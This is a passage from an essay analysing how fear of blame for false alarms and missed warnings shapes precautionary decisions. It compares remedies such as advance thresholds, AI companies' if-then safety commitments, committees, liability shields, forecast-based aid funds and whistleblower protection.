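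Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. The same problem would arise at Vesuvius if the scientists who estimate the probability of an eruption had to pay for the evacuation.

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A footnote in its policy already let it relax its own safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. People can't blame a company much for breaking a promise that it can show was always conditional, but they may trust its next promise less. In *Anthropic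 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz still thought it more honest to withdraw a commitment openly than to break it quietly later.

In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. For the most part, it sets the goals, grades itself and decides what to leave out. An outside reviewer has to check a report only in special cases.

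The August slowdown over Astra was a clearer test of OpenAI's commitment. The company's framework, first published in December 2023, counts a model as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced the slowdown the day after concluding that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had more evidence and no longer doubted that Astra was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

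OpenAI acted on a "cannot rule out" standard, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to continue. This addresses the uncertainty that troubled Anthropic, but it could also lead to many needless pauses. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had made them more urgent. The case is encouraging, but we can't conclude from it that the framework would have been enough without the attack.

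A commitment also doesn't reduce K, what an executive loses by pausing even if nobody blames him. With K at 2 and M at 7, cutting F from 3 to 0.3 lowers his threshold for pausing only from 50% to 32%. If K were 8, he wouldn't pause even if the danger were certain. Anthropic's experience fits this. It kept the safeguards it could sustain and gave up the promise that could have let its competitors get ahead.

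### Steps that officials can reverse

An official whose only choices are to do nothing or evacuate a city will want to be very sure before ordering an evacuation. If she can also put ambulances on alert or requisition buses, she can act usefully at a much lower probability. These steps have a lower C, and the blame for taking one needlessly is also lower. If F falls from 3 to 0.1 while M stays at 7, her threshold for acting falls from 30% to about 1.4%.

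Storing a vaccine before deciding to use it is one such step, but in 1976 officials feared looking worse with unused doses in the refrigerator than with none. A small early step may therefore increase the blame for a missed warning, because it shows that the official knew of the danger. The official would need to publish the condition for the next step at the same time, so that people can see why she hasn't taken it yet.

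Alert levels can also be easier to raise than to lower. From 2002 to 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security rated the threat of terrorism with five colours, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. Officials risked almost nothing by keeping it at yellow, but anyone who lowered it would have been an obvious target for blame after an attack. The department then switched to alerts with an end date.

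If an alert has an automatic end date, nobody has to sign an order declaring people safe, and anyone who wants to extend the alert has to give a reason. Japan's megaquake advisories, for example, lapse after a week. A review date is weaker because officials can simply carry on, as they did after reviewing the swine flu campaign in July 1976. Reviews would probably work better if officials had to write down a new probability each time.

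### Advisers and committees

Under the earthquake commission's plan, scientists estimate the probability and officials decide what to do. This should lower both F and M for the scientists, who can then report a small chance of disaster without ordering an evacuation. It also makes clear that officials are responsible for weighing the costs, which few seismologists have studied.

The separation is less complete if there is a published threshold. A volcanologist near Naples who raises her estimate from 9% to 11% has in effect ordered an evacuation. She can round up if she fears a missed warning or down if she fears a false alarm. One remedy is to ask several experts for estimates before they hear each other's, then combine them with a formula, as volcanologists have done on Montserrat since the 1990s. No single expert can then move the result far, and there is a record of each expert's estimate.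 The advisers who met about swine flu in March 1976 never had to give a figure.

A committee that makes the decision itself spreads the blame among its members. Whether this is good depends on whether it spreads the blame for false alarms or for missed warnings. Suppose an evacuation costs the town C = 1 and a flood costs it L = 100. A conscientious official weighs these costs along with the blame she would face, F for a false alarm and M for a missed warning. She orders an evacuation when the probability of a flood exceeds (C+F)/(L+F+M).

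| Share of the blame she bears | F | M | Her threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 | 7 | 3.6% |
| A tenth of the blame for either error | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| All the blame for a false alarm, a tenth for a missed warning | 3 | 0.7 | 3.9% |

If ten people share both kinds of blame equally, the official comes close to the town's threshold of 1%, because her fear of blame becomes small relative to her concern for the town's costs. If they share only the blame for staying silent, she does slightly worse than if she bore all the blame alone. This can easily happen, because one person usually signs an alarm, while nobody has to sign a decision to stay silent. For a selfish official who ignores the town's costs, sharing both kinds of blame equally leaves the threshold at 30%.

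It seems sensible for a committee to record votes against an alarm as well as votes for one. WHO's experience with its anonymous H1N1 committee suggests that publishing members' names is also sensible. Members may then worry more about their own reputations, but publishing the votes a few months after the decision might reduce that worry.

### Judging how people decided

An inquiry can judge an official by whether she decided sensibly with what she knew, rather than by how things turned out. If people accept its findings, the inquiry lowers both F and M for a careful official and raises them for a careless one.

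Psychologists call these two standards process and outcome accountability. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience. It also helps if the audience cares how they decide and people don't know what it wants to hear. When they do know, they tend to agree with the audience. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for arguments in their own defence. If an official hears about an inquiry only after the disaster, it is therefore too late to improve her thinking.

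A later experiment seems to weaken the case for ignoring outcomes. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be judged by different standards in a ten-month tournament. Those judged on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge, and those judged on both had some of each advantage.

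The forecasters answered many questions, so good and bad luck could even out. A mayor may face only one serious flood in her career, and the outcome is weak evidence of her judgement. It would make sense to judge forecasters by their results over hundreds of warnings and the mayor mainly by how she made her decision.

Judging a decision by what was known when it was made requires a record from the time, because hindsight bias affects witnesses as much as judges. Marzocchi and Woo list such a record as a benefit of their method, since an inquiry into a false alarm could follow each step of the calculation. A dated note can also give a court evidence of a veteran engineer's hunch. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documents should be required before continuing any frontier training run of the kind that had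 gone wrong. It hopes these documents will one day be as rigorous as "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use.

Officials can also use paperwork to avoid blame. An official may order a fourth study while a river is rising because it will look good in the file. To prevent this, an inquiry should treat delay as a decision and ask for the reasons behind it too. It may be harder to persuade the public to judge decisions by their reasons. Most of the people in the bypass experiment thought outcomes should count when judging a decision, and bereaved families will probably agree.

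### Shields, compensation and acting in vain

The United States now has a permanent law that allows the kind of protection from lawsuits that vaccine makers demanded in 1976. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can issue a declaration that shields those who make, plan for or give a vaccine, drug or device used against a health emergency. People injured by the product can sue only for wilful misconduct, but they can apply to a federal compensation fund.

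This reduces F, and it worked in the narrow sense that fear of lawsuits didn't delay Covid-19 vaccines in the United States as it had the swine flu vaccine. The compensation has worked less well. People generally have only a year after receiving the product to apply. The GAO found that by mid-2024 they had filed more than 13,000 claims, nearly all related to Covid-19, and the fund had decided only about a quarter of them.

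A liability shield without good compensation is risky because some fear of a false alarm is useful. A manufacturer that may have to pay for injuries has a reason to look for them before it sells 200 million doses. If the law removes that liability, the injuries still happen, but the people who could prevent them no longer pay for them. Compensation puts the cost in the government's budget, so officials have to count it as part of C. It also gives people who took a risk for others less reason to feel cheated, which may make them less likely to distrust the next campaign.

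The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it destroys to stop avian flu, but not for birds the disease has already killed, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early loses less. But some farms collected payments after more than one outbreak. Since the end of 2024, a large farm that has had an outbreak must pass a check on its precautions before restocking to be eligible for payment again.

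A similar distinction seems right for officials. The law can protect an honest warning without protecting carelessness in preparing it. American aviation has done this for decades. A pilot who promptly reports her own mistake to a NASA-run database can avoid a fine or suspension, unless she broke the rule on purpose or had an accident.

Aid agencies have gone furthest in accepting false alarms. In forecast-based financing, a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society agrees with forecasters on a trigger, a list of actions and a budget. When a forecast reaches the trigger, an international fund releases the money before the disaster. If the storm then turns away, the society doesn't have to pay the money back. Aid workers call this "acting in vain", and they budget for it. As long as donors remember what they agreed to, the agencies' F is close to zero.

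In July 2020 a flood forecast in Bangladesh triggered World Food Programme payments of about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. This is good evidence for sending money early. It doesn't show whether aid workers would have waited longer without the trigger or, because a flood did come, whether people would tolerate a false alarm. Funding triggered by forecasts suits cash and water containers better than evacuations, because families can use the money even if their homes stay dry.

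### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection lowers F for an employee who reports a danger. It also raises s for her managers, because they can no longer count on her silence. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the company's safety policy. California's SB 53 forbids some kinds of retaliation.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers does little by itself to encourage them to speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases where the whistleblowing employee was named, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or ended up with a different job. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money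 the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

A reward for correct warnings could greatly lower the threshold for speaking up for the AI researcher whose F is 1 and M is 0.5. If she gains 2 when a warning proves right, her threshold falls from 67% to 1/(1+0.5+2), or 29%. Halving her F would lower it only to 50%. But someone has to establish that she was right, which is easier for a fraud that has happened than for a catastrophe that people may have prevented. The reward might also encourage her to delay reporting a concern while she gathers enough evidence to make it worth reporting.

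Legal protection can set too high a threshold for reporting a danger. SB 53 covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her company's work poses a specific and substantial danger. An employee who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may have good reason to speak but be unsure whether she meets that test. Laws could instead protect any honest report to an approved recipient and let the recipient judge how serious the danger is.

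### The designs compared

| Design | Effect on blame | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold agreed in advance | Lowers F and M for those who follow it, raises them for those who don't | Worked calculations for volcanoes and earthquakes | Moves the pressure to whoever estimates the probability |
| If-then commitment by an AI company | Lowers F, raises M for ignoring a danger | OpenAI's slowdown over Astra; Anthropic's safeguards of 2025 | The company can withdraw it when obeying becomes expensive |
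| Graded steps with end dates | Lowers F for each step | Mostly case histories | A cheap step proves that officials knew of the danger |
| Separate advisers | Lowers F and M for the advisers | Case histories | Advisers can round their estimates up or down |
| Decision by committee | Divides F and M among the members | Little beyond the model | Members may share only the blame for silence |
| Judging the procedure | Lowers F and M for careful officials | Laboratory experiments and a forecasting tournament, with mixed results | Encourages paperwork and delay |
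| Liability shield | Lowers F | Covid-19 vaccines, compared with 1976 | Removes a useful fear of causing injury |
| Compensation for people harmed | Lowers F by reducing anger, and makes C visible | Poultry payments; slow decisions on vaccine claims | Can reward carelessness |
| Forecast-based fund | Brings F close to zero for aid workers | Fewer hungry households in Bangladesh | Hard to extend to disruptive precautions |
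| Whistleblower protection | Lowers F for employees, raises s for managers | Studies of corporate fraud | Employees often suffer anyway |
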